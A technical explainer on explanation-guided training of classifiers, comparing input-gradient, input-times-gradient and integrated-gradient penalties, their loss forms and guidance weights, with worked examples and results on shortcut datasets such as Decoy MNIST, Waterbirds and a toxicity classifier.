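# Choosing the attribution method and the loss in explanation-guided training

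## What explanation-guided training does and which choices it leaves open

Ordinary training of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, adjusts the model's parameters to lower a task loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Explanation-guided training adds an explanation loss, which depends on which parts of the input drove the prediction. An attribution method scores each part of the input by its contribution to one output of the model, and these scores form an attribution map. The explanation loss compares this map with an annotation mask, a grid in which 1 marks the parts the model should use and 0 the parts it should not. Researchers also call explanation-guided training model guidance, explanation regularization or explanatory interactive learning. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gave it the basic form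 that later work builds on.

Explanation-guided training is usually meant to stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the records had received better care, and the model learned the effect of that care. Such a model scores well on test data with the same pattern but fails on data without it.

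### Two datasets with a planted shortcut

Researchers often study the problem on data to which they have added the shortcut themselves. For Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues placed a 4×4-pixel gray square in a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 0 comes with a white square and a 9 with a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network with two hidden layers reached 96% test accuracy on plain MNIST but 55% on Decoy MNIST, where its training accuracy was 99.6%.

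The damage varies between experiments. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network on the same kind of data, and its test accuracy fell from 98.8% without the squares to 78.9% with them. Both networks stayed far above the 10% expected from random guessing, so they had learned something about the digits as well as the squares.

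The test half of Decoy MNIST is a shifted test set, meaning test data in which the link between shortcut and label is broken or reversed.

Waterbirds is closer to real photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made its images by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of land or water. The classifier has to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, and 95% of the training images show a bird on its usual background. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, built a harder version, Waterbirds-100, in which all training images show a bird on its usual background.

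| Group | Training, original Waterbirds | Training, Waterbirds-100 | Test, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,694 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,101 | 642 |

In the Waterbirds-100 training set, bird and background predict the label equally well, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. An unguided network tends to rely more on the background. Petryk and colleagues trained unguided networks on these images and scored them on the balanced test set, once with bird type as the correct answer and once with background. Averaged over the four groups, accuracy was about 70% for birds and 87% for backgrounds.

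The published validation set, which is used to choose settings and decide when to stop training, shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a set that contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, because choosing a model by its accuracy on the balanced set leaks information about the test data. In this version, bird type and background are perfectly correlated in training and validation but uncorrelated in testing, which is also the situation of someone who has collected only biased data.

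Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut, so papers usually report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Each group is one combination of label and background, and worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. On the original Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that a normally trained network had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On Waterbirds-100, the unguided network of Petryk and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of only 34.3%. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes, as one would expect of a network that mostly follows the background.

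Rao and colleagues fix the "worst group" in advance as waterbirds on land, although landbirds on water score lower in several of their own results. For one of their networks, guidance raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, but on landbirds on water only from 37.2% to 40.4%. The gain for the group that actually scored lowest is therefore about 3 points, not 13. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports that the Waterbirds dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. Some correct answers therefore count as mistakes, and differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

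### The objective and one training step

Rao and colleagues and Friedrich and colleagues both write the training objective in the same general form:

L = T + λ · E(A, M)

T is the task loss, usually cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. A is the attribution map, M is the annotation mask, and E is the explanation loss. The guidance weight λ multiplies E before it is added to T. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

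We can work through one training step by hand using a model with two inputs. Let x₁ be the brightness of a digit's stroke and x₂ the brightness of the corner square. The model computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a higher score means a higher probability for the correct class. After some training, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.5, so the model relies mostly on the square. The next image has x₁ = x₂ = 1.

1. Forward pass. The score is 2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.88. The task loss is −log 0.88, or 0.127.
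2. Attribution map. The simplest method is the input gradient: how much the score changes per unit of change in each input. For this model the map is just the two weights, (0.5, 1.5).
3. Comparison with the mask. The mask is (1, 0): use the stroke, ignore the square. An explanation loss that squares every score outside the mask gives 1.5² = 2.25. With λ = 0.1 it adds 0.225 to the total.
4. Update. The slope of the task loss is −0.119 for both weights, so on its own it would push both of them up. The explanation loss adds a slope of 0.1 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.3 for w₂ alone. With a learning rate of 1, w₁ rises to 0.62 and w₂ falls to 1.32. Without the explanation loss w₂ would have risen to 1.62.

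The total loss falls from 0.352 to 0.309 in this step, while the task loss rises a little, from 0.127 to 0.134. This rise is normal because the shortcut helps on the training data, and lowering the explanation loss makes the model rely on it less.

People can draw the masks by hand or use the bounding boxes or segmentation outlines that come with a dataset. Petryk and colleagues instead generated masks from text such as "a photo of a bird", using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions.

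A mask, whatever its source, can exclude a shortcut only if the shortcut occupies a different part of the input from the features the model should use. Petryk and colleagues describe a classifier that estimates a person's age and uses race as a shortcut. The same pixels of the face carry information about both, so no mask can separate them.

### Why the attribution method must be differentiable

The update in step 4 needs the slope of the explanation loss with respect to every parameter. The parameters affect that loss only through the attribution map, so gradient descent can't use the loss unless it is possible to compute how the map changes with each parameter. This was trivial in the two-input model because the map consisted of the weights. In a deep network, a gradient-based map is computed by backpropagation, which carries derivatives backwards through the layers, and the update has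 to differentiate that result a second time.

Explanation-guided training needs a differentiable attribution method, which rules out some popular ones. LIME perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, and RISE hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. Rao and colleagues left both out of their comparison because neither is differentiable. LIME would also be too slow. In rough timings on a laptop, Ross and colleagues found that it took 1.54 seconds per explanation on Decoy MNIST, against 0.000045 seconds for an input gradient. At that speed, LIME would need more than a day for a single pass over the 60,000 training images.

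An attribution map can be differentiable in theory but not in the available code. B-cos networks, whose layers produce an attribution map as part of their own computation, are an example. The original code excluded the relevant weights from the gradient computation, so Rao and colleagues had to write a new implementation before they could train on the maps.

### The choices

The general objective leaves A, E and λ open, and with A also the place in the network where the map comes from.

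What a score means depends on the attribution method. An input gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Other methods estimate how much a part of the input contributed compared with a blank input, or combine the activations of a late layer into a coarse heat map. These maps can look quite different for the same network and image, and the explanation loss acts only on the map the designer picked.

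The guidance layer is the network layer at which the penalized map is computed. A map at the input has one score per pixel, and training on it requires differentiating through the whole network. A map at the last convolutional layer takes less compute but is much coarser. For an image of 224×224 pixels, that layer in a ResNet-50, a common image network, has a 7×7 grid, so each score covers a block of 32×32 pixels. A small shortcut next to the object can fall into the same block.

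The form of the loss determines which attribution maps count as good. Some losses only penalize scores outside the mask. Others also require high scores inside it, sometimes spread evenly across the whole marked area. The difference matters most when the mask is a bounding box, because a box around a bird also contains a fair amount of background.

If the guidance weight λ is too small, the model keeps using the shortcut. If it is too large, the task loss has almost no effect, and Ross and colleagues saw accuracy drop to the level of random guessing. The standard approach is to try several values and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. This fails when the validation data contain the same shortcut, because the model that uses the shortcut most may score best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the two loss terms are roughly equal. In their test, being off by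 a factor of ten did not significantly affect accuracy.

Values of λ do not carry over from one setup to another, because the explanation losses differ so much in scale. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most experiments, and Petryk and colleagues used 10,000 on Waterbirds. For one squared loss, Rao and colleagues used values as low as 0.000005. A comparison that held λ fixed across losses would mostly measure these differences in scale.

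### What the loss constrains

The explanation loss acts on the attribution map, and its effect on the model's behaviour depends on how the map relates to that behaviour. Researchers distinguish plausibility, which is how well the map agrees with the human annotation, from faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. A map can be plausible without being faithful, for instance when it highlights the bird in an image but the prediction depends on the background.

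Ross and colleagues start from the premise that if explanations faithfully describe the model's behaviour, then constraining them should change that behaviour. The condition holds exactly in the two-input model, where lowering the map's score for the square is the same as lowering w₂. It can fail in a slightly more complicated model, such as one whose output is 2p, capped at 1, where p is the brightness of the square on a scale from 0 to 1. At p = 1, small changes in p don't affect the output, so the input gradient is zero, yet removing the square drops the output from 1 to 0. A penalty on the input gradient is therefore zero for this image and doesn't stop the model from using the square.

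The explanation loss itself measures plausibility, so a more plausible map after training is almost guaranteed and proves little. Other maps of the same network can look quite different, as Friedrich and colleagues found when they measured the share of the shortcut region that each map marks as active. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut is a square, a penalty on input gradients reduced this share from 23.1% to 0.0% in the input-gradient maps. The share fell only from 38.7% to 13.3% in maps from Grad-CAM, a method that works on a late layer, and from 59.8% to 32.1% in LIME maps. The input-gradient maps alone would suggest that the square had lost all influence, but the other two kinds of map do not support that conclusion. The penalty did change the network, since test accuracy returned to 98.8%, the level reached by training without squares.

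The result on photographs of skin lesions was less encouraging. The known shortcut is a coloured patch next to some lesions. A penalty on Grad-CAM maps cut the active share of the patch from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy on test images without patches stayed at 88.4%. The unchanged accuracy does not show that the network still relied on the patches, because training may have replaced one shortcut with another. Friedrich and colleagues found signs of further shortcuts in the same images, such as dark corners. Accuracy on a shifted test set has the advantage of not depending on an attribution method, but it can only reveal a shortcut that stops working under the shift.

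## Penalizing input gradients

Ross and colleagues built their explanation loss on input gradients. For one image with input values xᵢ, mask values mᵢ and predicted class probabilities pₖ, the loss is

E = Σᵢ [ (1 − mᵢ) · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ ]²

The inner sum adds the log probabilities of all classes, and its derivative with respect to xᵢ is the score of input i. The factor 1 − mᵢ removes the scores inside the mask. The loss squares the remaining scores and sums them. The full training objective also includes weight decay, a small penalty on the squared parameters.

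This loss does not reward large gradients inside the mask. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding them but decided against it, because the gradients of relevant inputs should often be small when an image is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

The logarithm is necessary because the probabilities themselves always add up to 1, so the gradient of their plain sum is zero. The sum over classes also matters, as a model with two classes shows. Suppose that the predicted class has probability p, the logistic function of a score s. Each possible gradient is then the gradient of s multiplied by a factor:

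| Score s | p | Factor for p | Factor for log p | Factor for log p + log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.119 | −0.76 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.99 |

After some training, most predictions are confident, so a penalty on the gradient of p or log p would be close to zero whatever the model relies on. The summed version keeps almost the whole gradient of the score for these predictions, but it vanishes at p = 0.5. Ross and colleagues found that the choice made little difference in practice, though the sum was slightly more stable than the logarithm for the predicted class alone.

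### The gradient and the decision boundary

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their scores tie. The difference between the scores doesn't change along the boundary, so its slope in every direction along the boundary is zero. The slope in a given direction is the dot product of that direction and the gradient of the score difference, so the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. Likewise, at an input away from the boundary, the gradient is perpendicular to the contour of equal score difference that passes through that input.

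If the gradient has no component for x₂, the contour runs parallel to the x₂ axis at that point, so a small change in x₂ doesn't move the input across it. Shrinking the masked components of the gradient turns the boundary until the masked inputs no longer matter, at least nearby. Ross and colleagues concede that other methods are better at showing which parts of an image are salient, but they consider gradients exactly right for constraining the boundary.

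### Differentiating twice

A network with a single hidden unit illustrates the second differentiation. Let the output be f = v · max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), and let the mask exclude x₂. While the unit is active, the first differentiation gives ∂f/∂x₂ = vw₂, so the squared penalty is v²w₂². Differentiating this penalty with respect to the parameters gives 2v²w₂ for w₂ and 2vw₂² for v. The update therefore shrinks both w₂ in the first layer and v in the second.

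The penalty's derivative with respect to b is zero, although b helps determine whether the unit is active. When the unit is inactive, all of these derivatives are zero, however large w₂ is. The penalty contains no information about what would happen if a different input activated the unit.

This procedure is called double backpropagation, and Ross and colleagues credit Drucker and Le Cun with using it in 1992 to improve generalization by penalizing all input gradients. The extra computation depends on how many outputs the penalty treats separately. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) counts 2L − 1 + C(3L − 1) linear operations for a network with L layers and C separately penalized outputs. A ten-layer network therefore needs 19 operations for ordinary training, 48 with one penalized output and 309 with ten. Ross's loss sums over the classes before differentiating, so it needs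 only one gradient.

In measurements, the loss still slows training and increases memory use considerably. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, timed it on batches of sixteen 224×224-pixel images. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, training slowed from 12.1 to 2.6 steps per second and memory use rose from 4.4 to 9.7 GB. On the smaller ResNet-18, training slowed from 38.5 to 12.5 steps per second.

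### The 2017 experiments

Ross and colleagues used small networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. Their simplest dataset, Toy Color, consists of 5×5-pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three top-middle pixels all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true, so either rule is enough to classify every image. Ordinary training learned the corner rule on every restart. When the loss penalized gradients in the corners, the network used the top-middle rule instead. This required masks for about 1,000 images (5% of the dataset), or only 50 if every training batch included some masked images. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

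For a second test, they joined two unrelated datasets into one called Iris-Cancer. Each row holds four measurements of a flower and thirty of a tumour, matched so that both sets predict the label. Test accuracy averaged 92% over 350 random splits, and fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they penalized the gradients for the flower measurements during training, accuracy was almost the same with and without those measurements. On Decoy MNIST, penalizing the gradients for the corner squares brought test accuracy back to the level of plain MNIST.

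They also tried training without annotation masks. Their procedure trains a network, marks the inputs whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one, and trains a new network with a penalty on the marked inputs. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy of plain MNIST. In later repetitions the gradients became more even and easier to interpret, but by the last one the network was using the squares again in some cases.

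These results come from small networks trained on data with an obvious shortcut and an easy alternative. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested several explanation losses on a ResNet-18 with planted shortcuts of different types and strengths. Accuracy on images with randomized shortcuts improved for only some combinations of loss and shortcut, and it hardly improved when the shortcut had been weak in training.

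### A linear model with a reversed shortcut

In a linear model the gradient is the same at every input, so we can calculate the effect of the penalty exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut is x₂ = y, and the true feature is x₁ = y + e, where e is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The model computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient with respect to x₂ is w₂, so training minimizes the squared error plus λw₂².

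1. The error on one example is y − f = (1 − w₁ − w₂)y − w₁e.
2. Since y² = 1 and the noise is independent of y, the mean squared error is (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁².
3. The total loss is (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + λw₂².
4. At the minimum both derivatives are zero, which gives 1 − w₁ − w₂ = w₁ and 1 − w₁ − w₂ = λw₂.
5. Hence w₁ = λw₂. Putting this into the first equation gives w₂ = 1/(1 + 2λ) and w₁ = λ/(1 + 2λ).

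Now suppose the shortcut reverses in the test data, so that x₂ = −y. The mean of the output times y, which should be positive, is then w₁ − w₂ = (λ − 1)/(1 + 2λ). The last column of the table assumes normally distributed noise.

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Training error | Mean output × y, reversed | Correct sign, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0 | 50% |
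| 10 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.454 | 0.43 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.49 | 84% |

Without the penalty, the model puts no weight on the true feature because the shortcut has no noise. As λ increases, the penalty reduces the weight on the shortcut, and the weight on the true feature rises to compensate. It cannot exceed 0.5, the best weight for predicting y from x₁ alone. The training error increases with λ throughout, so anyone who chose λ by the error on data with the same shortcut would choose 0.

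The example favors the method because it has only one shortcut input, whereas the corner square in Decoy MNIST has 16 pixels. If the linear model has 16 identical copies of x₂ and λ stays at 10, the optimum has w₁ = 0.278 and a combined weight of 0.444 on the copies, so the mean output after reversal is −0.17. Because the loss squares each weight separately, 16 small weights add up to a much smaller penalty than one large weight. The guidance weight therefore has to grow with the size of the shortcut region.

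### Input times gradient

A closely related attribution method multiplies each component of the gradient by the corresponding input value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The gradient is a rate of change, while the product estimates how much the output would decrease if xᵢ were set to zero.

According to Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, attribution methods all compare the output at one point with the output at modified points, and differ mainly in which modifications they use and how they summarize the comparison. The plain gradient uses a tiny change. Input times gradient extends the same slope in a straight line to an input of zero.

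In a linear model the straight line is exact, and the products add up to the output (apart from any constant term). A squared penalty on the product for x₂ then averages to w₂² times the mean of x₂². In the example above, x₂² is always 1, so the two penalties are identical and give the same weights. If a single masked input takes other values, switching penalties only rescales λ.

With several inputs, the gradient and its product with the input differ because of units and the choice of zero. Recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 makes the gradient 255 times smaller and its square about 65,000 times smaller, but leaves the product unchanged. The product, however, depends on which brightness counts as zero. In the Decoy MNIST training images, the square has a brightness of 255 for the digit 0 but only 30 for the digit 9. For equal gradients, a squared penalty on the product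 would be 72 times weaker for a 9 than for a 0. If the shortcut were a black patch, the penalty on it would be zero, unless preprocessing had moved the zero point, as it often does.

The gradient multiplied by the input is as local as the gradient alone. Where the gradient is zero, as with the capped output in the earlier example, the product is zero too.

### When the gradient is small only at the training points

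A nonlinear model can reduce the penalty to zero while depending only on the shortcut. On the data from the linear example, the model f = (3x₂ − x₂³)/2 outputs 1 at x₂ = 1 and −1 at x₂ = −1, so its training error is zero. Its slope, (3 − 3x₂²)/2, is zero at both points, so the explanation loss is also zero for any λ, but every prediction is wrong when the shortcut reverses.

Training isn't guaranteed to find such a function, but a deep network is flexible enough to come close to one. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate was the feature to ignore. With the gradient penalty alone, the decision boundary was nearly vertical next to every training point, as the penalty requires, but it curved between them, and only strong weight decay straightened it.

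Their explanation is that a gradient penalty constrains the function at the training points and affects it elsewhere only if the function is smooth. They support this with a theorem about Gaussian processes, a statistical method in which a length scale sets how quickly the fitted function can vary. Even if the slope with respect to the shortcut is zero at all training points, the output still changes when the shortcut changes, and this change becomes small only for long length scales. They derive a similar result for a two-layer ReLU network, in which the possible change grows with the size of the weights.

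Weight decay smooths the function by flattening it in all directions, including those of the features the model should use, and the gradient penalty can do the same. Heo and colleagues measured the typical size of the gradient on their version of Decoy MNIST. In the best network trained with the penalty, the gradient in the part of the image to be ignored was only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient in the rest of the image. The penalty had reduced the gradient across the whole image, including the part the model should use.

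*Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) changes the loss so that shrinking every gradient by the same factor doesn't lower the penalty. It keeps the summed log-probabilities but minimizes the ratio of the gradients at irrelevant nodes to the gradients at all nodes.

Another difficulty is that deeper layers may still respond to features penalized at the input. Zhang and colleagues placed text labels in the corners of chest X-rays and trained a ResNet-18 with the gradient penalty. In the examples they show, the labels can reappear in the activations of deeper layers. A few images are weak evidence, and strong activations at a label don't prove that the prediction depends on it.

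### Perturbing the masked inputs

Heo and colleagues propose changing the irrelevant pixels during training and requiring the prediction to stay correct. Their objective is the ordinary task loss plus the highest task loss that changing those pixels can cause, with each pixel changed by at most κ. This tests the output itself at some distance from the training image, without using an attribution map. For the cubic model above, a change of 0.1 would reveal little, because the output at x₂ = 0.9 is still 0.986. A change of 1 brings the output to 0 and a change of 2 reverses it, so the method needs a large κ.

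For a deep network, finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so they compare three approximations. The first adds random noise. The second searches for a harmful change with seven steps of gradient ascent, as in adversarial training. The third, interval bound propagation, passes a range of pixel values through the network to obtain guaranteed bounds on the output, but it works well only for small networks. They also combine the second and third with the gradient penalty.

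The table gives their worst-group accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs, and the running time on the skin-lesion data relative to ordinary training.

| Training | Decoy MNIST variant | Plant leaves | Skin lesions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 2.3 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | not given |
| Searched change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 4.9 |
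| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 2.2 |
| Searched change + gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 7.0 |
| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | 3.5 |

The most striking result is the jump to about 95% in the first column. This dataset is much harder than the original Decoy MNIST, on which all the methods did equally well. The shortcut fills half of the image and swaps places with the digit at random, and in the test images it indicates a wrong digit. It also does so in the validation images, so the settings were chosen using data with the same shift as the test set.

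The figure for the gradient penalty alone is also uncertain. Heo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 46.2% in their main comparison, but between 21.5% and 36.2% in a separate table of settings. The gap may be due to weight decay, which they tuned for the main comparison. All of these accuracies are far below those of the combined methods.

Heo and colleagues attribute the benefit of combining perturbations with a gradient penalty to the number of irrelevant pixels. In a linear model with D shortcut inputs and one true feature whose noise has variance 1/K, training with random noise of variance 1 on the shortcut inputs divides the total weight between shortcut and true feature in the ratio D to K. With a hundred shortcut pixels and K = 1, almost all the weight goes to the shortcut. The same argument applies to the gradient penalty, because under squared error, noise of variance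 λ on x₂ adds exactly λw₂² to the expected loss of a linear model, which is the gradient penalty. Both methods therefore weaken when the shortcut is spread over many pixels, as in the 16-copy example, and a linear model can't explain why their combination does so much better than either.

Their measurements on trained networks offer a better clue. With interval bounds, the gradient in the irrelevant half was only 5% of the gradient in the rest, compared with 26% for the gradient penalty. But the interval-bound network's gradient in the irrelevant half was still large in absolute terms, at 6.7. The combined method made both the ratio and the absolute gradient low.

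The results on real photographs are less dramatic. The plant-leaf test images have their backgrounds replaced by a uniform average colour, so any method that stops the network from using the background should do well on them. In the skin-lesion data, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a coloured patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Worst-group accuracy was 4.3 points higher with the penalty than with ordinary training, but the penalty's results had a larger standard deviation between runs, 7.4 points.

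The loss of accuracy from the penalty is clearer in a test on six classes from Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with masks for relevant and irrelevant regions. The ordinary network, a pretrained ResNet-18, reached 96.4% accuracy, which fell to 87.5% when Heo and colleagues added noise to the irrelevant regions. With the gradient penalty, accuracy was 88.3% without noise and 82.2% with it. The penalty made the network less sensitive to the irrelevant regions but less accurate in both conditions. Combining the penalty with the searched change gave 94.6% without noise and 93.8% with it.

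### Penalizing the gradient in a neighbourhood

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, apply the gradient penalty to a region around each training point. They argue that the gradient at a single point is a poor signal because, in a network trained without smoothing, an imperceptible change to the irrelevant pixels can alter it drastically. Their loss uses the largest masked gradient within a distance ε of the training point, changing only the masked inputs. If that maximum is δ, then moving the masked inputs by a distance r within the region can change the output by at most δ · r, a bound that penalizing the gradient only at the training point does not provide.

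In the cubic model, the slope is zero at x₂ = 1, 0.285 at x₂ = 0.9, and 1.5 at x₂ = 0. Even a small region therefore produces a penalty where the original loss has none, and a region from 1 to −1 would expose the full dependence on the shortcut.

The exact maximum is again impractical to compute for deep networks. Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, by gradient search or by computing an upper bound, and they test the method on networks up to the size of ResNet-18 and the language model BERT. They report an average accuracy gain of 6 percentage points over earlier methods, including those of Heo and colleagues. They also report good results when only 20% of the training examples have masks. Their loss directly controls the gradient throughout the region, so they argue that it doesn't need the heavy weight decay that also suppresses useful features.

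## Penalizing integrated gradients and related attributions

Integrated gradients follow the gradient along a whole line that ends at the training point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start the line at a baseline, an input that should contain no information, such as a black image or a text whose word vectors are all zero. For an input x, a baseline x′ and a model output F, the score of input i is

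IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope with respect to input i along this line, and the factor in front is how far input i moves. With a baseline of zero, replacing the average slope with the slope at x gives input times gradient.

The scores of all input features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. If the baseline and the input differ in only one feature, that feature's score must equal the whole change in output. *Robust Attribution Regularization* extends the definition to units in an intermediate layer, so the guidance layer doesn't have to be the input.

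### A saturated output

A network with one input shows how integrated gradients differ from the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. In their example, the input is x = 2 and the baseline is x = 0.

1. The gradient at x = 2 is 0. A squared penalty on it is also 0 and has no effect on the parameters.
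2. On the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the average slope is 0.5.
3. The input travels a distance of 2, so the integrated gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0), as completeness requires.
4. Suppose that the network multiplies this output by a weight v, currently 1. The integrated gradient is then v and the squared penalty is v². Its slope of 2v makes training shrink v, and with it the dependence on x.

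The gradient penalty misses this dependence, as it did for the capped output and the cubic model. For the cubic model at x₂ = 1, the integrated gradient from a baseline of 0 is 1.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. In the example, 10 equally spaced points give 0.8 and 50 give 0.96, if the slope at the kink counts as 0. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error below 5%. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to the change in output and using more points if they don't.

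### What the baseline and the path can hide

The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, so a black baseline leaves a black patch unpenalized, as input times gradient does. Suppose a classifier recognizes harmless skin lesions by such a patch and computes f = 1 − x₂, where the brightness x₂ is 0 on the patch and 1 on bare skin. The patch then gets a score of (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0. A white baseline would give this patch a score of 1, but would give a white patch a score of 0. With the black baseline, bare skin in the same place gets a score of −1, but a mask that marks only patches doesn't cover it.

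*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) shows that integrated gradients with a black baseline failed to highlight black pixels when applied to an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Integrating along the straight path can also miss a dependence. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Along the path, x₁ is always the smaller value, so it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0, even though setting x₂ to zero would change the output from 1 to 0. If x₂ is the shortcut, penalizing its integrated gradient has no effect here. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat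 subjective which result is preferable, but the choice matters if the score is used as a penalty.

They argue for the straight line because no other single path always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove new uniqueness results under different sets of conditions. Such proofs don't guarantee better attribution maps. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compared methods on eight image datasets and found that those with stronger theoretical properties did not always beat those that need less computation.

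Researchers are still discussing which integration path to use. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that the straight line introduces all pixels at once and often accumulates noisy gradients. Their path introduces the coarse structure of the image first and the details later. They report cleaner maps, but this result concerns explaining networks, not training them.

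### Integrated gradients in a toxicity classifier

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) used integrated gradients to correct a classifier for toxic comments. They trained it on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, 9.7% of which were toxic. Words such as "gay" appeared so often in the toxic comments that a classifier learned to treat them as signs of toxicity. A convolutional network trained in the usual way assigned a toxicity probability of 0.915 to "I am gay" and 0.085 to "I am straight".

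The network represents each word as a vector of 128 numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the integrated gradients of these numbers. The explanation loss is the squared difference between this score and a target. Liu and Avci set the target to 0 for a list of identity terms and left all other words unconstrained. They chose a guidance weight of 10⁶ based on performance on validation data. After training with the penalty, the two sentences had probabilities of 0.141 and 0.144.

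They tested the network on ordinary comments and on template sentences, such as "I am …" and "I hate …", filled in with different identity terms. The template sentences are a shifted test set, because the identity term no longer predicts the label. In the table below, F1 combines the share of toxic comments found with the share of flagged comments that are toxic. AUC is the probability that a random toxic sentence gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The last two columns are sums, over all identity terms, of the distance between the term's error rate and the overall rate.

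| Training | F1, ordinary comments | AUC, templates | False-positive gaps | False-negative gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| More weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Identity terms replaced by one symbol | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Integrated-gradients penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added to a trained network | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

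Replacing every identity term with the same symbol removes the gaps by construction, but it also removes useful information and lowers F1. The penalty nearly closed the gaps without either drawback. Two more passes over the data gave most of the benefit in a network that had already finished ordinary training.

The template results are good evidence that the network's behaviour changed, since they don't depend on an attribution map. Liu and Avci did not try a penalty on plain gradients, so the results don't show that integrated gradients were necessary. They also point out that the network now ignores identity terms even when someone uses one as an insult.

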